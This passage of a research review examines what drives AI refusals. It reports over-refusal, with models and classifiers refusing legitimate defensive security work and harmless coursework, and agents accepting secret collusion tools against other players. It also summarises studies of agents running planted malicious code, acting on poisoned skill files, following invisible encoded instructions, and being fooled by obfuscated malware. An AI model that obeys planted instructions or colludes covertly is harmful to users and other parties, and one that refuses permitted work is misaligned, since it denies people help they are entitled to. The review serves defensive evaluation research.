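In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) varied the description of a tool rather than the request. Their agents played competitive games in groups of four and could accept or refuse a tool that would help two players at the expense of the others. One tool let the two players message each other secretly, and the other gave them secret strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair. A neutral version still described the access as private and exclusive but left out the references to unfairness and to fighting other players.

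The researchers tested twelve models this way, and then four newer ones. The table gives refusal rates, which are 100% minus the published acceptance rates.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the original twelve | 0% | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 42% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 51% |
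| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Ten models almost never refused either of these two offers. The other six each refused at least one tool when the offer called it unfair, and refused the same tool much less often, or never, when the wording was neutral. Claude Opus 5 accepted the "unfair" channel every time but refused the "unfair" hints every time, so wording alone doesn't explain refusals, even within a single model.

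The word "unfair" is alarming, but it also accurately describes what the tool does, so removing it removes evidence that the tool harms other players. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models refused because of alarming words rather than harm. The neutral offer still contained enough information to infer the harm, since a private advantage in a competitive game comes at someone's expense. The result shows at least that the models did not reliably make that inference.

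The intermediate versions suggest that no single keyword was responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing both tools when the researchers removed only the unfairness label or only the claim that the game's designer was offering the tool. Without the label, Qwen2.5-72B kept refusing the channel but accepted the hints 86% of the time. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted every offer of the channel in the full "unfair" version, but refused 81% of offers without the label and all offers without the claim about the designer. That claim may have made the offer look authorised, but it is unclear why removing the unfairness label would raise refusals.

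When the offer included a warning about ethical concerns over using the tool, seven of the ten models that had accepted it without the warning refused at least 84% of the time.

The researchers also offered harmless tools for analysis and guidance. When told that every player could use them, Qwen2.5-72B accepted every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. With neutral wording, both models refused the harmless tools more often than the unfair ones. Averaged over the two tools of each kind, Claude refused 81.5% of the harmless offers and 25.5% of the unfair ones, and Qwen refused 100% and 26%. Zeng and Rudzicz take this as evidence that neutral wording does not simply make the models accept anything. That is fair, but the difference is also the opposite of what we would expect if the models were refusing because of harm. The harmless tools differed from the unfair ones in more than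 fairness, so something else about them may have led the models to refuse.

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the neutral channel offer every time, but refused it every time if the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even when the prompt said that the evaluator could not see its decision. The tool, the game and the other players were the same in both cases, so this result isolates the effect of a surface sign quite well.

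Whether an agent should refuse to use a tool in a game is debatable, and the other players lose only points. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes the models refuse than about how dangerous they are.

### Malicious code in a repository

In the tests so far, the risky action was the request or the offer itself. Agents also come across harmful material while doing something else. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing code in copies of 20 real software projects and asked a coding agent to do ordinary work there. In half of the runs, the malicious code was openly in a file that the task would lead the agent to, and in the other half, that file only called a script stored elsewhere that contained the code. The rates below combine the two placements. An attack succeeded if a fake server received the stolen data. An alert means that the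 agent identified the malicious content as suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it, so alerts include more than refusals.

The main experiment used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, in about 480 runs per task:

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
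| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |

The malicious code would have done the same damage in every task, but the share of runs with an alert ranged from about 1% to 35% across tasks. This could be partly because agents doing some tasks never opened the poisoned file. But even when agents did read it, they raised alerts in 35.7% of installation runs and only 11.3% of testing runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat configuration as something to check when setting up a project, but test files as something to execute when running tests.

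That is plausible, but the location of the malicious code also differed. It was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other tasks. Agents may be warier of unexpected commands in configuration files, whatever the task. Either way, the context in which the agent encountered the code affected its alertness, even though the harm was the same.

Running tests also produced the most successful attacks and fewer alerts than installation with GPT-5.5, with a different coding agent, and with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code was the most resistant overall.

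### Why non-execution is not refusal

The bug-fixing row has the fewest successful attacks and the fewest alerts. Fewer attacks succeeded because fixing a bug involves selective reading and editing, which made the agents less likely to run the poisoned file, not because they were especially vigilant.

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents would act on malicious skill files, which have turned up in public collections. They took 471 real attack commands, had six language models write innocent-sounding descriptions for them, and put each command into a skill file as a routine setup step. Then they asked two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to build a small web app in the same folder. A panel of three judge models labelled a run "exploited" if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed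 that it had.

By that definition, the attack worked in 96.1% of Gemini CLI's runs and 74.0% of Qwen Code's. The remaining quarter or so of Qwen Code's runs were not necessarily refusals. The researchers sorted the 843 runs without an "exploited" label by what the agent had done. Some of the counts here are calculated from their published percentages.

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code | Both |
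|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the setup step | 44 | 377 | 421 |
| Mentioned it, then moved on | 50 | 186 | 236 |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Declined it as unsafe | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| Total | 111 | 732 | 843 |

Only 112 runs contained an explicit safety refusal, which is 13.3% of the unexploited runs and 1.99% of all 5,629. In half of the unexploited runs, the agent never mentioned the setup step. In 74 cases, Qwen Code chose not to act on the step because it called it irrelevant. Those decisions were based on scope, and the agent might have responded the same way to a harmless command unrelated to the task.

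The 1.99% counts only refusals that the agents stated. An agent that noticed the danger and skipped the command without saying so would appear in one of the first two rows, so the true share of safety refusals could be higher, though under these labels it cannot exceed 15%. The labels for Qwen Code are less certain than those for Gemini CLI, because the three judges agreed about its runs no more often than chance. A human check of a sample found an exploitation rate of 70.9% for Qwen Code, close to the panel's figure.

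Execution was an even less informative measure. Yang and colleagues confirmed execution of the command in only one of the 5,629 runs. Each run ended after two minutes, and the test environment restricted what agents could do, so most agents were cut off after stating their intention. Counting every run without confirmed execution as a refusal would give a refusal rate of 99.98%.

Refusals are only one part of the share of harmful actions that an agent leaves undone:

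Share not executed = refused + overlooked + set aside as irrelevant + failed or ran out of time

An agent's success and failure rates can change independently of its refusal rate. In *RedCode*, the GPT-3.5 agent refused short summaries about half as often as code. Summaries still look safer by completion rate, because the agent failed on them more often and carried out fewer operations (69.1%, against 79.3% from code). When Guo and colleagues removed the alarming words from web addresses, refusals fell by 22 points but successful attacks rose by only 7, because the agent failed more often.

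The wording of an ordinary task can have the same effect. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, very short, vague instructions lowered the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 20.5%. The attacks may have failed more often because the agents did less work. In one case the researchers examined closely, the agent with the vague instruction made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. Zhu and colleagues first suggest that vague instructions make an agent explore more and so discover the poisoned files, but that explanation fits their figures less well, because alerts also fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%.

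An agent can also run malicious code and still object to it. Adding security rules to an agent's ordinary skill files raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate changed only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which is within the margin of error. The alert often came after the malicious code had run.

A benchmark that reports only completed attacks will thus tend to make weak agents look more willing to refuse than they are. As agents become more thorough and fail less, more attacks will succeed even if their willingness to refuse stays the same. Counting refusals, failures and completed actions separately, as *RedCode* does, avoids much of this problem. Yang and colleagues also did not test harmless setup steps for comparison, so their results do not show whether Qwen Code skips those just as often. Qwen Code was exploited in only 38.5% of the runs with commands for sending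 data out. This may be because the commands were harmful, or only because sending data out has little to do with building a web app.

### Encoded instructions and the missing cells

Encoding has received much less attention in agents than wording or placement. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid instructions inside trivia questions, using characters that people cannot see but models can process. The hidden instruction was harmless and asked only for a different one-word answer. Five models received the questions with and without a tool for running Python code, and followed the hidden instruction at these rates:

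| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Subtracting these compliance rates from 100% does not give refusal rates, because a model that ignored the hidden instruction may have missed it, failed to decode it, or decided that the visible question took priority. The Python tool made decoding easy, and the replies that complied usually included decoding code. Most of the compliance also came from prompts that told the model about the hidden text. Without that help, models with the tool complied at most 11% of the time. The increase mainly reflects greater ability rather than less caution.

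Graves also compared a plainly worded hidden instruction with one worded like a typical attack. The attack-like wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2. Since the instruction was harmless in both versions, these drops look like a response to alarming language. For Claude Sonnet 4, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. But the attack-like version always came with full decoding instructions, while the plain version sometimes came with partial instructions or none. That difference could explain Sonnet's increase, and the wording itself probably lowered compliance for Opus and GPT-5.2 by more than these figures show.

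None of these experiments varies both encoding and harm in an agent that acts. In terms of the earlier two-by-two, they cover the following combinations:

| Study | What changed in form or setting | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Chat or tools | Plain only | None in the refusal rates |
| Gupta and colleagues | Chat or tools, pressure | Plain requests | Plain requests |
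| Guo and colleagues | Code or description, web address | Several forms | None |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Alarming or neutral wording | Both wordings | Different tools, without the alarming wording |
| Zhu and colleagues | Task, placement of the code | Open and indirect | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Author of the innocent description | Disguised only | None |
| Graves | Hidden encoding, with or without a tool | None | Encoded only |

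The only results for encoded requests to tool-using agents come from harmless requests, and they are compliance rates instead of refusal rates. Other studies report figures for plain harmful requests, but they used different models, tasks and definitions of refusal, so subtracting one study's rate from another's would not isolate the effect of encoding. The chat experiments offer little guidance on the missing results, because encoding raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others, and tools also change the threshold for refusal.

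## How language models judge obfuscated code

Researchers have tested all four combinations of obfuscation and harm on a related task, in which a language model reads a software package and classifies it as malicious or harmless. Packages are bundles of reusable code that developers download from public collections, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Attackers upload malicious packages to these collections, and security companies now use language models to help find them. An agent that inspects a script before running it makes the same judgement, and a mistake could lead it to refuse a harmless script or run a malicious one.

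Judging code to be malicious is a different decision from refusing to work with it. A scanner is instructed to look for malware, whereas an agent installing a package may never consider whether it is malicious. An agent can also run code and object afterwards, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' tests, or decline a file that it thinks is probably harmless. Most scanners must answer "malicious" or "benign", but an agent can ask for a readable copy. Obfuscation can also affect the two decisions differently. In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused to assist with readable code that worked like malware but analysed an obfuscated version.

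### Opposite errors on obfuscated packages

In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) obfuscated 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless Python packages with an off-the-shelf tool. The tool gives variables random 32-character names, rearranges the program's structure and encodes its text strings. The main purpose was to test their own detector, IntelGuard, but they also tested two general-purpose models on the same packages. GPT-4o flagged 62.12% of the harmless packages as malicious, while GPT-4o-mini missed 84.86% of the malicious ones.

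*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a very similar test of GPT-4.1 with the same obfuscation tool. GPT-4.1 flagged 637 of 1,019 obfuscated harmless packages (62.5%) as malicious, so GPT-4o's result was not unique to that model. The published errors for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are enough to fill in the two-by-two table, using the share of packages flagged as malicious instead of the refusal rate. Some GPT-4o-mini figures are approximate because they are calculated from its overall accuracy.

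| Model | Malicious, plain | Malicious, obfuscated | Harmless, plain | Harmless, obfuscated | Harm effect | Surface effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 62.5% | 65 points | 29 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 15% | 2% | 9% | 50 points | −37 points |

GPT-4.1 flagged nearly every malicious package, obfuscated or not, so obfuscation mainly added false alarms. GPT-4o-mini's results are close to the "obfuscation hides harm" pattern, which predicts effects of 50 and −50 points.

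Despite these opposite errors, a "malicious" verdict on an obfuscated package was weak evidence from either model. By the likelihood-ratio rule, this verdict from GPT-4.1 multiplies the odds that a plain package is malicious by about 20, but the odds for an obfuscated one by only 1.6. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio on obfuscated packages is about 1.7. A "harmless" verdict on an obfuscated package is strong evidence from GPT-4.1, which missed about 1% of the malicious packages, but almost no evidence from GPT-4o-mini.

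Guo, Song and colleagues suggest that the models raised false alarms because they treated random names as malicious in themselves, and missed malware because they could not tell which parts of an obfuscated program still revealed its behaviour. This explanation fits the errors, although the error rates alone do not establish it. The verdict a model defaults to when it cannot read a file probably matters too. Guo, Song and colleagues say that SocketAI, a detector that uses language models in several stages, defaults to "benign" when it cannot work out what a Base64 string contains. Another model might default to "malicious" for the same string. An agent in that situation might refuse, so a scanner's misses do not necessarily predict that an agent would run the file.

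The comparison has some weaknesses. The plain and obfuscated packages given to GPT-4o-mini came from separate test sets. The plain harmless ones were among the most downloaded on PyPI, and a model may recognise a famous library by the names in its code, which obfuscation removes. The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and newer models may read this kind of code much better.

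A smaller experiment found a similar increase in false alarms in models from three companies. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) asked the models whether each of 40 C functions was secure. Half were secure and half had a security flaw. After obfuscation, ChatGPT-4o wrongly flagged 15 of the 20 secure functions, up from 5. Gemini Flash 2.5 went from 8 to 13 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 8 to 14. Each model still caught at least 16 of the 20 flawed functions. Böke and Torka write in their discussion that obfuscation pushed the models towards calling flawed code safe, but their results show the reverse. People don't obfuscate code to hide programming mistakes like these, so obfuscation should be weak evidence that a function has one, and the extra false alarms look more like a response to code that is hard to read.

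Reassuring names can cause the opposite error. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares how people and models understand obfuscated code, reports that misleading names can make models give wrong answers with high confidence. Models trained to reason at length were more robust.

### Perfect detection and a harmless "Hello, World!"

In other tests, language models appear to judge code very well. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash only the code that had changed since a package's previous version. Each model flagged all 209 malicious samples. Of 2,000 typical updates, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, GPT-4o flagged 8, GPT-4-Turbo 16 and Gemini 75.

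The 209 samples had limited variety because 163 were malicious copies of well-known packages, apparently all from one campaign to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The other 46 were known malicious updates. The researchers also used tools to standardise variable names and layout in all the code. This made harmless and malicious code look more alike than they originally did, which may have prevented some false alarms.

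The researchers counted 23 obfuscated updates among the 46 known malicious ones, and the models caught all 23. The models' explanations cited heavy obfuscation as a possible sign of malice and showed only a superficial understanding of what the obfuscated code did. A model that reacted only to obfuscation would also have caught these updates.

To test whether obfuscation could trigger a false alarm, Wyss and colleagues wrote an update that runs a heavily obfuscated string as code. The code only prints "Hello, World!", but all three models classified the update as malicious. The researchers do not say how many times they ran the test, so the error rate is unknown. The update also combines two warning signs, because running a string as code is risky even when the string is readable. Testing the same update with the string in plain text would have shown how much the obfuscation contributed.

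The same researchers then tried to get malicious updates past the models. Heavy obfuscation tended to raise suspicion, and the models flagged every attempt to persuade them that the code was harmless. Milder changes that left the code looking ordinary were more successful. Some misled GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini, and a combination of them also misled GPT-4o. The researchers tested only two types of attack, so the results do not give a general miss rate. They suggest that models judge code partly by how strange it looks, so they can overreact to harmless code and overlook harmful code.

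### How typical packages hide the problem

A model can have a low false positive rate on typical packages and a high one on obfuscated harmless packages, because few typical packages are obfuscated. The overall rate is a weighted average:

Overall false positive rate = (share obfuscated × rate on obfuscated) + (share plain × rate on plain)

GPT-4o's 8 false alarms in 2,000 updates give an overall rate of 0.4%. Suppose it flagged 62% of obfuscated harmless updates, as it did with Python packages, and never flagged a plain one. Then 13 obfuscated updates among the 2,000 would be enough to produce all eight false alarms. (The real false alarms had mixed causes. Six involved sensitive operations, a category that includes encoding and encryption but also fetching scripts and changing files, and the other two involved large deletions.)

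Wyss and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on live updates to popular npm packages for almost three months. It flagged 7 of the 7,661 updates it analysed (under 0.1%). Six came from two packages with obfuscated code. One downloads videos from social media, and the other uses obfuscation to protect the licence check for its paid features. The seventh update uploaded a file as part of a test script. The researchers found nothing explicitly malicious in any of them, though they thought the video tool was worth a manual check because it might break websites' terms of service. An average user would almost never see a false alarm, but the developer of an obfuscated package could see one with every release.

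GPT-4.1 also made far more errors on obfuscated packages in one study than on ordinary packages in another. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. They chose harmless packages of at most 260 lines so that their length would be closer to that of typical malware. GPT-4.1 made almost no errors on this test, but it flagged 62.5% of obfuscated harmless packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a problem that a benchmark of short, ordinary packages would not have revealed.

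The other 12 models were much less reliable even on these packages. Of all combinations of model, prompt style and randomness setting, 51% produced more false alarms than correct detections, while only 1.6% missed more than half of the malicious files. Prompt style mattered much more than the randomness setting. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and an agent's instructions usually differ from a scanner's.

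### Decoding before judging

If a model cannot identify what obfuscated code does, one remedy is to decode the code before asking for a verdict. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built CASHEWS, ordinary software that prepares files from npm packages for a language model. It undoes the encodings it recognises, and because decoding one layer often reveals another, it repeats this until it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a limit. If some text becomes readable only when part of the program runs, CASHEWS runs that part in isolation. It then separates bundled modules, removes code that seems unable to affect sensitive operations such as network requests, and shortens very long names and strings.

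In one case, decoding changed the verdict for the right reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash first judged a malicious package to be probably a legitimate commercial library, noting that heavy obfuscation made it hard to audit but did not prove malicious intent. This sensible reasoning would have been correct for the package with the obfuscated licence check in Wyss and colleagues' live test. But after CASHEWS decoded the malicious package, the code showed that its supposed licence check sent system information and credentials to an outside address. The two packages looked similar on the surface, and only their behaviour distinguished them.

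Encoded content can push a verdict in either direction. A Base64 string made the harmless package described earlier look malicious, but an encoded string in a malicious package seems to have made that package look less suspicious. CASHEWS could not decode the string because it was also compressed, so it cut most of it out. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score for the package, on a scale from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly malware), then rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The new verdict was correct, but the model still had not seen what the hidden code did. It may have been reacting to the remaining instructions for unpacking and running the code, which were easier to notice after the cut. This is only one file, and it would be useful to know how the model scores harmless packages after the same cut.

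The main evaluation covers 512 large files, of which 166 were malicious and 346 harmless. Some remained too large for the models even after processing. For these, a fallback sent only the three pieces of code with the most sensitive operations and data sources. With a single prompt asking for a score, the error rates were:

| Model | Misses, original file | Misses, after CASHEWS | Misses, with fallback | False alarms, original file | False alarms, after CASHEWS | False alarms, with fallback |
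|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% | 24.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Misses fell by as much as 18.6 percentage points, and false alarms rose by at most 1.7. The models could not scan about 30% of the original files, and the researchers counted these as harmless. That makes sense for a scanner that has to process a whole registry, but it means much of the improvement came from making files short enough to read.

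Comparing verdicts on the same files before and after processing gives a better idea of how CASHEWS affects judgement. With the single prompt, it corrected 27 misses across the three models but caused 18 new ones. It also removed three false alarms and caused four. The net gain was nine detections, far fewer than the 46 or so implied by the "after CASHEWS" column. On the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them small enough to scan without processing, CASHEWS sometimes made detection worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's miss rate rose from 7.3% to 8.5% with the single prompt and from 9.5% to 13.2% with a longer, multi-stage procedure. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that CASHEWS is mainly useful for large files.

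The evaluation provides little evidence on whether decoding protects harmless packages, because the models flagged so few of them to begin with. Those low rates are good news about newer models, but the results do not separate obfuscated harmless files from the rest, so they could hide the same problem as the typical npm updates.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* provides better evidence on harmless packages. Its detector, PyGuard, uses a language model to translate code into a sequence of actions, such as opening a connection and then running a command. Renaming a variable does not change this sequence. PyGuard compares the sequence with patterns from known malicious and harmless packages, and uses the model to judge only the cases that remain unclear. On the obfuscated packages, GPT-4.1 alone flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless ones and missed 13 malicious ones. PyGuard with GPT-4.1 flagged 25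 harmless packages and missed 10 malicious ones, so most of GPT-4.1's false alarms were avoidable. However, the patterns came from the same collection of packages as the test and might work less well on other code.

IntelGuard takes a similar approach. It summarises the behaviour of sensitive pieces of code and retrieves explanations that human analysts wrote about similar attacks. On obfuscated packages, it missed 2.7% of the malicious ones and flagged about 4.3% of the harmless ones. Obfuscation still affected it, since it flagged only 0.5% of the harmless packages that weren't obfuscated. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the benefit of the extra information, because IntelGuard runs on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini.

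Noirot Ferrand and colleagues distinguish between asking whether code is malicious and asking what it does. A model can often judge whether code is malicious from the obfuscation alone, but it needs the decoded code to work out what the code does. Models also find this second task harder. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, models averaged 0.91 out of 1 for verdicts with the best settings for each model, but only 0.52 for identifying the specific features that made a package malicious. An agent that is supposed to refuse because of harm has to work out what the code does, and a good score on verdicts does not show that it can.

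## Refusals and malicious files in real use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected the requests. Records of real use are harder to interpret, but they show what people ask models to do and what attackers publish.

### A cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 chats from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so the paper counts every refusal as an over-refusal. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

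The researchers searched the requests for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They also searched for signs of authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team. Both went with more refusals:

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |

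Refusals also varied by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The competition made these requests legitimate, but the models could not verify that it was taking place. One student asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network. The same tool would work on a network the user was not authorized to access, so a refusal may have been a response to possible harm. Requests for help with hardening, which means securing a system's settings, had the highest refusal rate, even though possible harm is harder to see in them.

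Part of that rate may be a counting error. Campbell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a set list. The list includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful reply about malware or insecure settings might easily contain. In a sample of 200 replies, this method gave a refusal rate of 50%, while human reviewers found 35%. If the extra matches were concentrated in replies about attacks, they would also exaggerate the effect of attack-related words.

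The paper calls the requests without those words "semantically equivalent", but the researchers sorted existing requests rather than writing matched pairs. Students who used the word "exploit" were probably asking for different things from students who didn't. It is still plausible that wording had a real effect, because the 19-point difference is similar in size to the effects that Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found when they added one alarming word to a prompt. But the competition data include no harmful requests, so they cannot show whether harm mattered more than wording.

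The authorisation result has a similar problem. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models take a claim of authority as a sign that the request is sensitive, or as a familiar trick. Students may also have been more likely to claim authority when a request sounded bad, or after a model had already refused a similar one. Either habit would make refusals more common among requests with such a claim, even if the claim had no effect.

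To test the statement's effect directly, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The published rates imply that roughly 130 requests contained such a statement, so the drop amounts to about 11 fewer refusals. The paper describes rewriting requests that models had refused and reports no second attempt with the original wording. Since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, some of the drop could be chance.

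Requests with both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, at 50%. That figure appears to come from only about ten requests.

All three models date from 2024, and they answered single chat messages. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents, because a person can rephrase a refused request while an agent may stop. Their worry is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the experiments with tools showed that agents can also refuse less often than chat models.

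### Why the word list predicted so little

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

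| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attack-related words and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |
| Which kind of model answered | 0.623 |
| Text embedding | 0.827 |

A text embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The classifier that used embeddings predicted refusals well, but the one that used words and authorisation did barely better than chance. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that attack-related words nearly tripled the refusal rate.

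The two results are compatible because the words were rare. For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula is:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with the feature)

The published rates imply that about 118 requests contained one of the eleven words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The words appeared in about 12.4% of the 291 refused requests and 3.9% of the 2,099 answered ones. The formula gives an AUC of 0.54. A word can greatly raise the chance of refusal in the few requests that contain it without helping to predict refusals among the rest, and nearly 88% of the refusals here involved none of the eleven words.

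The low AUC shows that alarming words cannot be the main explanation for refusals in this competition, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that "offensive vocabulary, not intent, drives refusals". It does not rule out that these words cause problems for users who need them.

Campbell and colleagues infer from the embeddings that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones. This is plausible, but an embedding also reflects topic, style and many words that were not on the list, and it may reflect how much damage the requested help could do. A classifier that predicts refusals from all of these together cannot show which of them the models responded to.

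Models also often refused one request but answered similar ones. On average, about a third of the ten requests most similar to a refused request were refused, compared with 12.3% of those most similar to an answered request.

### What developers disclose about false alarms

Developers have published little about how often their classifiers for cyber misuse block harmless work. Anthropic describes four categories of use for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. It aims to block prohibited use and high-risk dual use, allows some low-risk dual use, and does not intend to block benign use.

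The policy lists obfuscation and packing in its prohibited category, as ways to evade security software. It lists malware reverse engineering, which often means working out what obfuscated or packed code does, in its benign category. A classifier therefore has to distinguish requests to hide code from requests to read hidden code, although the two share much of their vocabulary.

The classifiers also have a deliberate "safety margin", so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and a request must "look very clearly safe" to get through. Some sensitivity to appearance is therefore a design choice. Whether that choice is good depends on how many harmless requests the margin blocks for each harmful one it stops, and Anthropic's description does not give that number.

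The closest published figure is that the classifiers passed fewer than 5% of sessions to another model, according to early Anthropic data reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and biology and other subjects as well as security. As with the typical npm updates, the average could be low even if the rate is high in the few sessions that involve security work.

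The refusal rate can be much higher in an affected subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a standard set of graduate science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The drop implies that Fable 5 refused roughly two in five questions.

The same article reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, the agent passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted replies to Claude Opus 4.8, or 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted replies on about 15% of tasks, but they do not show how many of those diversions were mistakes.

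User complaints provide examples of blocks but can't establish how often they happen, because the number of complaints depends on how many people use the product and bother to report a problem. In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports of Claude Code blocking apparently harmless material, according to SC Media. The reports followed an update to the classifier for Claude Opus 4.7, and the blocked material included cybersecurity coursework and prompts written in Russian. If the use of Russian triggered the blocks on those prompts, that would be a clear case of blocking based on a surface feature.

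Developers can reduce false alarms once they notice them. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests, although the published comparison is a diagram without measured rates.

### Judging content, intent or identity

Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about a user's intent and authority. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, instead proposes in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request, because anyone can lie about their intent.

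Its main example is a pair of prompts that ask for identical actions in a cloud system, including extracting credentials and deleting audit logs, and differ only in the stated intent. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. Changing the stated purpose made the models more willing to help, whereas statements of authorisation went with more refusals in the student competition. One hand-picked pair cannot show which effect is more common, but both are responses to statements that do not change what the action does.

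Irregular's framework rates each request as low, moderate or high on five scales:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could result if the user meant to attack
- how much technical expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A developer then chooses a rule. The strictest one in the article allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Irregular's experts rated the cloud request as moderate in potential harm and limited in defensive benefit, so a model following this rule would refuse both versions. Secure configuration would probably be allowed, because it offers clear defensive benefit and little help to an attacker. The framework would remove the inconsistency without the model having to guess whether the user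 is telling the truth.

Irregular's framework is less helpful with an encoded script, because models often fail to identify the script's technical content. Irregular also acknowledges that experts currently assign the ratings by hand, and that the framework is applied to one request at a time, so it can miss an attack that a user has split into harmless-looking parts.

Ignoring intent altogether also discards some useful evidence. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a user's claim to be a defender should barely change the odds, because an attacker can make it as easily as anyone else. An admission of malice is stronger evidence, because legitimate users have little reason to make one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals more freedom, but Anthropic forbids any request with stated malicious intent, even from the program's most trusted users.

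That programme relies on evidence about the account instead of a claim in the prompt. Individuals show government identification, and companies that want to use Claude for authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems must also supply proof such as professional accreditation. Approved users at the lowest of the three levels can use Claude for malware analysis and incident response, two of the tasks that models often refused in the competition. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of trusted access for defenders.

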